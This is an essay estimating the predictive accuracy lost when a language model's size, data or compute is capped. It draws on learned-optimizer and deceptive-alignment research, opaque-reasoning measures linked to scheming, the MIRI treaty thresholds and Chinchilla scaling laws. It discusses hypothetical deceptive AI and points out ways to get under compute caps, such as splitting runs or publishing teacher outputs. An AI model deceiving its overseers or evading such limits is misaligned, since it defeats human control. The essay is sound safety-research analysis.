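# The predictive performance given up by limiting a model's size, data or compute

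## Why limit a predictor's size, data or compute

A predictive model, or predictor, is a machine-learning system trained only to predict data, such as the next piece of a text or the next frame from a camera. Large language models start out as predictors. Some AI safety researchers would rather get useful work out of predictors than build agents that pursue goals, and some proposals set a ceiling in advance on the predictor's size, its training data or the computation used to train it. The ceiling is meant to make training less likely to produce a system with goals of its own, but it also makes the predictor less accurate.

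*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes a detailed case for working with predictors. It treats the process that collected a model's training text as a kind of camera pointed at the world, and the model as a predictor of what the camera will show next. To get work out of the model, a user supplies the start of a record, such as a researcher beginning a project, and asks for the likely continuation a year later. Prediction is attractive for safety because it is a simple goal. Once a model contains a good picture of the world, specifying "predict the next observation" takes almost no further information, whereas specifying "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal. Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is the easiest to instil of the potentially useful goals they know.

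### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The training text is split into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and the number of tokens, D, measures the training data. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, C is roughly 6 × N × D. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. After training, the model only makes predictions, which takes about 2 × N operations per token.

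The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on the token that actually comes next is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one tenth gives 2.30. A model's "loss" usually means its average loss over a large body of text, and lower is better. An average of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the right token.

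No model could remove all of this loss, and the part that must remain is called the irreducible loss, E. If a text reports a series of fair coin flips, for example, no model can average less than 0.69 nats per flip. Ordinary prose has many milder cases, such as the name of a minor character or the choice between two synonyms. Limiting a model's size, data or compute can only affect the loss above E.

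Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and they are usually among those trained with the most compute. They are the relevant comparison for a limited predictor.

### How a predictor could turn into an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the standard statement of the worry about goals. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, is an optimizer, and sometimes the network it produces may be one too. The literature calls such a network a mesa-optimizer;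 "learned optimizer" is a plainer name.

Programmers don't write a learned optimizer's objective. Training settles on an objective that gave good results on the training data, and more than one objective can do that. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which from its performance in training. The paper treats deceptive alignment as the most worrying case, in which a system with some other objective behaves well during training because good behaviour gets it selected.

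Training a model purely to predict can probably also produce a learned optimizer, though most discussion of this problem concerns agents trained by reward. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states that this can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the stronger claim that a competent predictor will be a learned optimizer "in some capacity", because a model predicting what will appear on a web forum tomorrow can't simulate the entire world in equal detail and has to allocate its effort.

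That kind of optimizing is fairly harmless, but a model whose outputs are perfectly good predictions might also search internally over algorithms and run one that solves the problem at hand but has a harmful objective. Unlike an aligned agent, a pure predictor has no reason to avoid this. Predicting people also requires machinery for long-term planning, because people plan, and later training could put that machinery to another use. However, the authors point out that next-token prediction rewards nothing beyond the next token, and that a model gains little on it from representing its own situation, which deception would require. They think deception is less likely in predictors than in other systems, but that nobody can rule it out.

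### What a ceiling might prevent

The argument for limiting a model's size is that a small enough model has no room for a general search procedure, because size sets a hard limit on the complexity of the functions a model can represent. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second section of the 2019 paper, uses the term "algorithmic range" for the set of algorithms that training could find. A model that only stores the right output for each input will never be an optimizer, but the wider the range, the more likely it is to include one.

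Limits on training have a different rationale. Gradient descent improves a model by small steps, and a search procedure may be useless until a good part of it is in place, which makes it hard to reach. Less training should mean fewer chances of getting there. The same section offers a toy model that makes this a little more precise. Suppose a task comes in K kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies and P grows roughly with the number of training steps. Producing a learned optimizer that contributes x bits of its own in every situation costs f(x), and the rest of the budget goes into fixed rules, spread over the K situations. Each situation then gets

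(P − f(x)) / K + x

bits in total, and the assumption is that training picks the x that makes this largest. With K large, the first term shrinks towards nothing and internal search wins.

If each further bit of search takes more of the training budget than the last, the best x is the one where f′(x), the marginal budget required, equals K. This condition doesn't include P, so a ceiling on the training budget leaves the best x unchanged unless the budget no longer covers f(x), whereas making the data less diverse lowers x immediately. The paper warns that its simplifications are questionable, and I would not want a regulation to rest on this formula.

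It suggests that a compute limit would have to be low to help, and that what the tokens are about may matter more than how many there are.

A smaller model also does less computation per answer. Search happens in sequence (propose, evaluate, revise), and a transformer, the design behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers in which to do it before producing the next token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of this limit called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through steps that a person could read, such as written-out reasoning.

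Parameter count is only a rough guide to this depth, so a limit on N alone can miss large differences in it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares an ordinary Gemma 4 model with its diffusion counterpart, which refines a passage over repeated passes. If the information carried between passes is unreadable, the upper bound on depth is 21,235 for the ordinary model and 608,016 for the diffusion model, a ratio of 28.6. If it is readable, the ratio falls to 1.1.

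Some evidence suggests that planning inside language models grows with size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off features that represented the coming word made the models worse at choosing "an", so the models were using those features to make the choice.

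This is only weak evidence for a ceiling on size. Planning one word ahead is very different from pursuing a goal, and even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. The planning machinery also didn't appear all at once. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models already had planning features, and amplifying these fivefold drastically improved their "an" answers. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) links the formation of causally active planning sites to particular combinations of scale and architecture, which makes it hard to name a size that is safe in general.

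### Why a small model might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues raise an objection alongside the point about capacity. Training pushes a model of fixed size to get as much performance as possible out of its parameters, which favours compressed policies such as search procedures. In their example, writing down every turn of the solution to a long maze takes a lot of space, while a general method for finding a path through any maze takes little. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce the general method even if the model is trained on only one maze. A limit on size could then encourage the search it is meant to prevent.

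Even a small network can plan its moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a network with 1.29 million parameters, less than 1/400 as many as the smallest Qwen-3 model above. The network's internal state predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead, and changing that state changed the moves. Six extra steps of computation at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%.

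Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, prunes those that hit obstacles, and lets the stronger of two competing paths suppress the other. They conclude that a learned optimizer with agent-like behaviour exists. Its internal scoring differs harmlessly from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for each step, because the plan representation doesn't record path length.

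It is unclear how far this result carries over to predictors, because the network was trained by reinforcement learning on a single puzzle that requires planning, and it is recurrent, so it can reuse its few parameters many times before acting. It is also debatable whether the network strictly searches. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the best, though later work found competition between paths, which looks closer to that. Still, the result weakens the hope that a few million parameters are too few for an optimizer.

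### Running time and the minimal-circuits argument

The 2019 paper expected limits on running time to have the opposite effect. A learned optimizer searches for an answer each time it runs, so penalizing running time should push training to compute good rules beforehand and leave less to search. The paper also offered a conjecture, which it called speculative, that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit (a loop-free arrangement of logic gates) that solves a problem can't be a learned optimizer.

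Limiting the size of a dense transformer applies both pressures at once, because each parameter takes part in the calculation for each token. Halving N halves both the room for describing an algorithm and the operations available to run it. If Hubinger and colleagues are right about both effects, we can't tell from theory alone which direction a size limit pushes overall. Designs that separate parameter count from computation, such as recurrent ones, would change the balance between the two effects.

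Limiting a model's running time may not rule out deception, even though deception seems to take extra time. A deceptive model has to check whether it is still in training, and an honest one could skip the check. But the post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that the fastest solution to a task can still be deceptive, through meta-learning, which is learning how to learn.

For a few tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data", the minimal circuit stores a table of answers. With enough such tasks, the table grows too large, and the minimal circuit instead runs a learning procedure on whatever data it receives. If that procedure finds a deceptive model on at least one of the tasks, the minimal circuit for all the tasks combined will find and run the deceptive model when given that task. The pressure for speed applies to the circuit as a whole, but it doesn't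 make the circuit search for fast models. The quickest search may well return a simple model, and the case against deception is much weaker for simple models than for fast ones.

The argument depends heavily on both suppositions. One commenter on the post asked why the fastest program would learn a policy at all when it could have the right policy built in. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they can't write the direct program, and that this limitation doesn't apply to a minimal circuit. Someone replied that some sets of tasks are too large for a built-in policy. For example, it is hard to see what would beat a search such as gradient descent for finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function. The commenter agreed that a lookup table would do worse than search but still expected clever direct rules to do better. Another commenter noticed that the proof uses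 no property of deception, so it works equally well for any other trait, and the argument again depends entirely on whether such tasks exist.

The post concludes that a time penalty can't be the entire solution but might be part of one. A similar conclusion applies to ceilings. Less computation per answer probably leaves less room for internal search, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what a search that still fits will find.

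### Competitiveness

A safer design is competitive if developers can build it at comparable cost and it does comparable work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) was the first to separate these two conditions. A design has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger considers competitiveness important because doing nothing is also perfectly safe but doesn't help, since other people will build their systems anyway.

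*Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the same division and calls the first half "implementation competitiveness". A ceiling does well there, since smaller training runs are generally cheaper. Its disadvantage is almost entirely in performance. The paper expresses optimism that predictors can keep up with agents on any task that a group of highly capable people could finish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. But it assumes that the model already has the capability, which only needs drawing out, and a ceiling may remove that capability.

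They also note that loss is an imperfect measure of a model's ability to do useful work, since low loss requires predicting formatting and choice of synonyms as well as the substance of a text. They expect this to matter little as models improve, because the small details are easier to predict and further gains have to come from the harder material. A predictor limited in size, data or compute may never get far into the harder material, so a modest rise in its loss could come with a large drop in ability.

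Because the safety benefit of a limit is uncertain, the amount of predictive performance it gives up matters more. A limit that gives up little might be worth adopting on the chance that it helps, but a large loss needs a much stronger case than the arguments above provide, and it would tempt developers to build a far more capable unlimited model instead. A limited predictor may not need to match an unlimited one on every task, though. Hubinger counts a system as helpful if it is powerful enough to assist with further alignment research, and a limited predictor could conceivably do that even if it were far from commercially competitive.

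## Setting the ceiling and the comparison

Measuring the predictive performance lost to a ceiling requires first deciding what it limits, how high it is and which unlimited model to compare the result with. These details matter a lot because a developer who wants more capability will put effort into whatever the ceiling doesn't limit.

### Total and active parameters

A dense model has a single size, N. Many current language models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts of each layer exist in many versions, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has both a total parameter count and an active parameter count, which includes only the parameters used for a given token. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × D.

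A model's total and active parameter counts can differ widely. OpenAI reports that its open model gpt-oss-120B stores about 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them per token. It would meet a limit of 10 billion active parameters, but it has almost twelve times as many parameters as a limit of 10 billion total parameters would allow.

Whether to count total or active parameters depends on the reason for the ceiling. If the aim is to limit the room for a search procedure, the relevant count is total parameters, because an expert that the router seldom picks can still hold part of an algorithm. If the aim is to limit computation per answer, the relevant count is active parameters, or more exactly the number of sequential steps. A limit on active parameters alone leaves storage unlimited, and a developer can usually improve a model by adding experts without increasing the work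 per token.

A limit on total parameters is harder to get around, but it has loopholes too. A model can gain depth without adding parameters by passing each token through the same layers several times, as the recurrent Sokoban network did. A developer could also train twenty models just under the limit and write a program that sends each question to the most suitable one. That system would effectively be a mixture of experts, so a sensible rule would count the parameters of every model that helps to produce an answer.

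Limits on data are similarly ambiguous, because D can mean the tokens a model processes during training or the distinct tokens in its dataset. A developer can reuse the same text several times if the limit is on distinct tokens, or pick better text if it is on tokens processed. Neither limit controls the variety of tasks in the text, which mattered more than the amount of training in the toy model of learned optimizers.

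### Which training compute counts

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a predictor. Post-training follows and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. A ceiling on pretraining compute alone would leave post-training unlimited, so a developer could comply and still turn a modest predictor into a capable agent. That would be a strange gap in a rule about learned optimizers, because most of the worry about them concerns systems trained by reward.

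Lawmakers have mostly avoided this gap. New York's RAISE Act places safety and transparency duties on developers of "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law's text on the New York State Senate website, that count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

The EU's AI Act also uses training compute to decide which models carry extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to measure it. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to capabilities for the largest models, but only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters need be counted for others. They can estimate the total from the model's design, or from the hardware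 by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

Some of the compute in reinforcement learning isn't used to update the model. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the EU's hardware method and lists each reinforcement-learning stage separately. During each stage, 32 additional graphics chips ran another language model that judged the outputs, and the developers counted those chips for the full stage. A rule that counted only the compute used for parameter updates might miss them, although the judge's scores helped shape the result.

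### Teachers and synthetic data

Distillation, which means training a smaller student model on the outputs of a teacher, makes the choice of definition matter even more. Suppose a teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It writes training text for a dense student with 10 billion parameters. The developer throws away nine tokens in ten and trains the student on the remaining 1 trillion. At 2 operations per parameter for each token the teacher writes and 6 for each token the student learns from, the student's compute could be any of these:

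| What the developer has to count | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²² |
| The above, plus writing the text the student learned from | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| The above, plus writing the discarded text | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

So the same student is either far below a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP or about 500 times over it.

The European Commission asks developers of the largest models to count discarded text if it is private. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes the teacher's training. It also excludes the generation of publicly accessible synthetic text, on the grounds that such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. If a ceiling used the same rules, a company could cut the student's total from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²² FLOP by publishing everything its teacher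 generated, without changing the student.

New York's original definition also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped this provision.

Whether a ceiling should count the teacher depends on what the ceiling is for. A ceiling on size can leave out a teacher that produced the training text, because the teacher doesn't make the student larger. There is more reason to count the teacher under a ceiling on training compute, because a student may need much less training to learn a search procedure if its teacher has already learned one. But counting all of the teacher's training compute would effectively forbid distillation from any frontier model.

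### The thresholds in the MIRI proposal

The evidence about learned optimizers doesn't give an obvious number for a ceiling, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. The paper sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

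Article IV of the draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, hand over the code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

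Scher and colleagues explain in the article's notes that they put the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe with current algorithms, and want some margin in case algorithms improve. That is slightly below what the developers of strong models were using in August 2025; DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴. The post-training limit of 10²³ is for models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many have publicly available parameters. Governments can't realistically stop people from running those models, but they could stop large modifications.

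The monitoring threshold is set at 10²² FLOP partly because hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Models at that scale have seemed innocuous so far, and training one takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hobbyists rarely own. The draft also limits any cluster outside a monitored facility to the computing power of 16 H100s. At the chip's peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit on chips helps to enforce the limit on training.

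Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. They also propose restricting research into better algorithms, which would let developers get more capability from the same compute. The treaty's technical agency could still permit larger training runs for uses it considers safe, including self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and some narrow predictors might qualify.

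Articles II and IV limit each training run but have no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, which may leave a loophole. A developer might propose a series of post-training runs, each just under 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would see each run and could refuse it, so the limit would depend on their judgement as well as on the FLOP threshold.

The draft targets dangerous capability in general. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it bases its thresholds on what models at each scale have been able to do. The researchers also worry about systems with goals of their own, but a model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP could have such goals and still comply. By the researchers' reasoning, that would be tolerable because the model would be too weak to do much to achieve them. Choosing a ceiling to stop learned optimizers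 from forming requires evidence about what happens inside models, and for that purpose 10²⁴ FLOP could be too high or lower than necessary.

### Reasoning that leaves nothing to read

Measurements of unwritten reasoning are more relevant to the worry about internal search. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how hard a maths problem language models can solve if they have to answer immediately. He sees this as a proxy for opaque reasoning, which he considers a key risk factor for scheming, where an AI secretly works towards goals its developers didn't intend.

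The result is a 50% time horizon, the length of problem, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time. Greenblatt used easy maths problems and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each would take a median participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. He didn't time people solving them. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon was doubling roughly every nine months.

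Greenblatt thinks the estimated times are roughly reasonable but would prefer times measured from real people. If every estimate were wrong by the same factor, the 3.5 minutes would be wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. An error that grew with the difficulty of the problem would affect both.

These figures suggest that frontier models can do a few minutes' worth of human reasoning without writing down anything a person could check, and that the amount is growing. They don't identify a safe model size. Successive models differ in data and training method as well as size, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the growth came from parameters. Solving a school maths problem mentally is also very different from pursuing a goal.

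The method could still help developers choose a ceiling. A developer could train increasingly large models by the same recipe, measure each one's horizon and stop when it reaches a level fixed in advance. This would base the limit on an amount of hidden reasoning, which is closer to what people worry about than a parameter count is. Someone would still have to decide how many minutes are acceptable, and there is currently no good basis for that decision.

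### Choosing the rival

A developer who adopts a ceiling when others don't has to compete with today's frontier models. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses one five-hundredth of that compute.

The true frontier is probably higher. Developers of leading closed models generally don't publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, and labels the figure low-precision. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents newer estimates of the compute available to five top developers, but these combine research, training and serving users, so the compute used to train any single model can't be worked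 out from them. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of growth at that rate would raise the ceiling from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the ratio from 500 to 2,500.

The comparison can also err in the other direction, because the usual formulas for loss describe pretraining, and some of a frontier model's total compute may have gone into reinforcement learning. If half of Grok 4's compute did, the gap in pretraining compute would be 250-fold. Neither correction makes the comparison useless, because loss changes slowly with compute, but a result that depends on whether the gap is 250-fold or 2,500-fold deserves little trust.

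If a ceiling is meant to last, models under it should be compared with future frontier models, and there may be many of those. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. On current trends, Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

If everyone has to obey the same ceiling, the competitive disadvantage mostly disappears, leaving only the differences between permitted models, such as a pure predictor and an agent trained within the same limit. People would still miss out on whatever larger models could have done for them, so comparing with the frontier still measures a real loss. The MIRI draft is a mixed case because it would let people go on using existing models, so a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would have to compete with older ones trained with hundreds of times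 as much.

### Two ceilings to work with

The examples from here on use a frontier of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and two separate ceilings. One is a limit of 10 billion total parameters across every model that helps produce an answer, with no limit on training. There is no evidence that this size is safe, and the planning features in smaller Qwen-3 models are a reason to doubt it.

The other ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. It covers pretraining and post-training together, but not the training of any teacher model. The developer may divide the compute between size and data in whatever way gives the best predictor. A dense model at both ceilings would train on about 17 trillion tokens.

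## Calculating the loss given up

To estimate how well a model would predict before anyone trains it, researchers use a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to the losses of many smaller training runs. The most widely used one depends only on size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) fitted this formula to the losses of more than 400 models, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained to test the paper's conclusions.

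E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α, the size term, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, since even a perfectly trained model of that size can't represent every pattern in language. B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The size term shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the data term does so as D grows, at rates set by the exponents α and β. Their sum is the reducible loss.

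Because the size and data terms are added together, using more data can't reduce the size term, or vice versa. Most of the consequences of a ceiling follow from this.

The original fit of the five constants contained errors, so the usual choice is now a refit by Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and obtained

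L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a size term of 0.357 nats and a data term of 0.356, so its loss should be about 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53 nats per token. All the losses calculated below use the same constants and are not measurements.

### The compute-optimal split

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training data. Since C is about 6 × N × D, doubling the size means halving the number of tokens. The best split is the one that no small shift in either direction can improve. Replacing D with C/(6N) in the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

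αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is what the model gains from a small percentage increase in size, and the right side is what it loses from the matching decrease in data. Combining this condition with N × D = C/6 gives the compute-optimal size and number of tokens:

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). With the refitted constants, G is about 0.120, a is 0.513 and b is 0.487.

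Since a and b are both close to one half, model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, which was the main result of 2022. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier advised spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers had followed this advice, building ever larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

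Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its models, so the losses it measured partway through long runs were higher than short runs would have reached with schedules matched to their length. This made training on less data seem less effective than it was, and contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data.

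The best ratio of tokens to parameters also changes little with compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this ratio from the same formula and shows that it doesn't depend on compute when α and β are equal. With both exponents near 0.35, the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A. The refitted exponents differ slightly, so the best ratio falls from about 23 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOP to about 15.5 at 5 × 10²⁶.

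To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model also from DeepMind. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, whereas Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the refitted formula, Gopher has a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, so most of its reducible loss came from too little data. Chinchilla's terms are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075, and their sum is smaller.

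The real models differed in the same direction. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 and Gopher 7.75. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be thought of as the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which may have included more of the test passages. However, Chinchilla also did better on nearly every other test they tried.

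### How loss falls with compute

At the compute-optimal split, the size term is always β/α, or 1.05, times the data term. The reducible loss is therefore (1 + α/β) × A/N^α, and since N grows as C^a, it falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is −0.178. Filling in the constants gives a formula in compute alone:

L(C) = 1.8172 + 2709/C^0.1783

Reducible loss falls slowly as compute increases. Ten times as much compute removes about a third of it, and removing half takes about 49 times as much.

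For the frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute-optimal model would have 2.3 trillion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Its loss would be 1.864 nats, of which only 0.047 is reducible. Most real frontier models are probably smaller and trained for longer. But 1.864 nats is the lowest loss the formula predicts for a dense model with that much compute, so it is a demanding standard for a limited model.

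### A ceiling on size

If a developer can't exceed N parameters but can train for as long as it likes, the data term shrinks towards zero and the size term stays. The loss approaches a floor of

E + A/N^α

For 10 billion parameters, the size term is 0.160 and the floor is 1.978.

It helps to ask what size of compute-optimal model would have the same loss as this floor. A compute-optimal model with N* parameters has a reducible loss of (1 + α/β) × A/N*^α. Setting that equal to A/N^α and solving gives

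N*/N = (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

which is about 6.8. A size-limited model can therefore at best match a compute-optimal model 6.8 times its size, no matter how much training it gets. For a limit of 10 billion parameters, the matching model has 68 billion parameters and 1.26 trillion tokens, and takes about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

That is slightly below Chinchilla in both size and compute. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, so it implies that no dense model with 10 billion parameters could predict this kind of text better than Chinchilla if both used the methods and data of 2022. This is a strong claim, and Chinchilla is now more than four years old. A dense model of that size trained with better methods or a stronger teacher could outperform it.

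A size-limited model also approaches its floor slowly as training data increases. A 10-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.13 when trained on 200 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for its size. The loss falls to 2.06 with 1 trillion tokens and 2.01 with 15 trillion, and would be 1.99 with 100 trillion.

The run with 15 trillion tokens is probably the most realistic of these. Its loss is 0.145 nats above the frontier's. It takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but its equivalent compute, the amount a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss, is only 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Most of the run's compute therefore goes into making up for the missing parameters. The frontier's equivalent compute is about 2,650 times as large.

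### Over-training and the critical size

Training a small model for much longer than is compute-optimal is called over-training, and most developers now do it even without a ceiling. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens and Google trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). That is about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter.

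The reason is the cost of running the model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led developers to do this. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, for example, Meta increased the training compute without increasing the model's size.

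The formula also gives the price of a smaller model in extra training. At the compute-optimal split, the size term makes up 51.3% of the reducible loss and the data term 48.7%. Cutting the size to a fraction k of the optimum multiplies the size term by k^−α. To keep the same loss, the developer has to multiply the tokens by some number m that satisfies

0.513 × k^−α + 0.487 × m^−β = 1

and the compute is then k × m times what it was. C doesn't appear in this equation, so the same trade-off applies at every budget.

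| Size, relative to the compute-optimal model | Tokens needed for the same loss | Compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| One third | 6.3 times | 2.1 times |
| One quarter | 18 times | 4.5 times |
| One fifth | 70 times | 14 times |
| One sixth | 710 times | 120 times |
| One seventh or less | No finite amount | No finite amount |

Harm de Vries introduced the critical model size in 2023, using the original Chinchilla constants. He noticed that a model could be made considerably smaller than the compute-optimal size and reach the same loss with little extra compute, up to a region where the extra compute rises steeply. He placed this region at around 30% of the optimal size, where the compute roughly doubles, and warned against treating it as a sharp threshold. With the refitted constants, the compute doubles at about a third of the optimal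 size. The sharp limit is at 1/6.8 of the optimal size, where the size term alone equals the compute-optimal model's entire reducible loss.

A developer can make up for a mild size limit by using more compute. For example, a developer who would otherwise train a 20-billion-parameter model can comply with a 10-billion limit and lose no accuracy by using about 26% more compute. A severe limit puts some levels of accuracy out of reach, however much compute the developer uses. The same 10-billion limit is severe for a frontier model whose compute-optimal size is 2.3 trillion parameters, more than 200 times the limit.

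There is some direct evidence that the formula still works for over-trained models. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on up to 640 tokens per parameter. They accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, using runs that took 300 times less compute. Applying the formula to a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,500 tokens per parameter, is still a moderate extrapolation.

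Gadre and colleagues also found that the reducible loss falls with compute at about the same rate for over-trained models as for compute-optimal ones. This might seem to contradict the existence of a floor, but their result holds the ratio of tokens to parameters, M, constant, and a ceiling on size doesn't. Assuming equal exponents, they rewrite the Chinchilla law as

L = E + (a′M^η + b′M^−η) × C^−η

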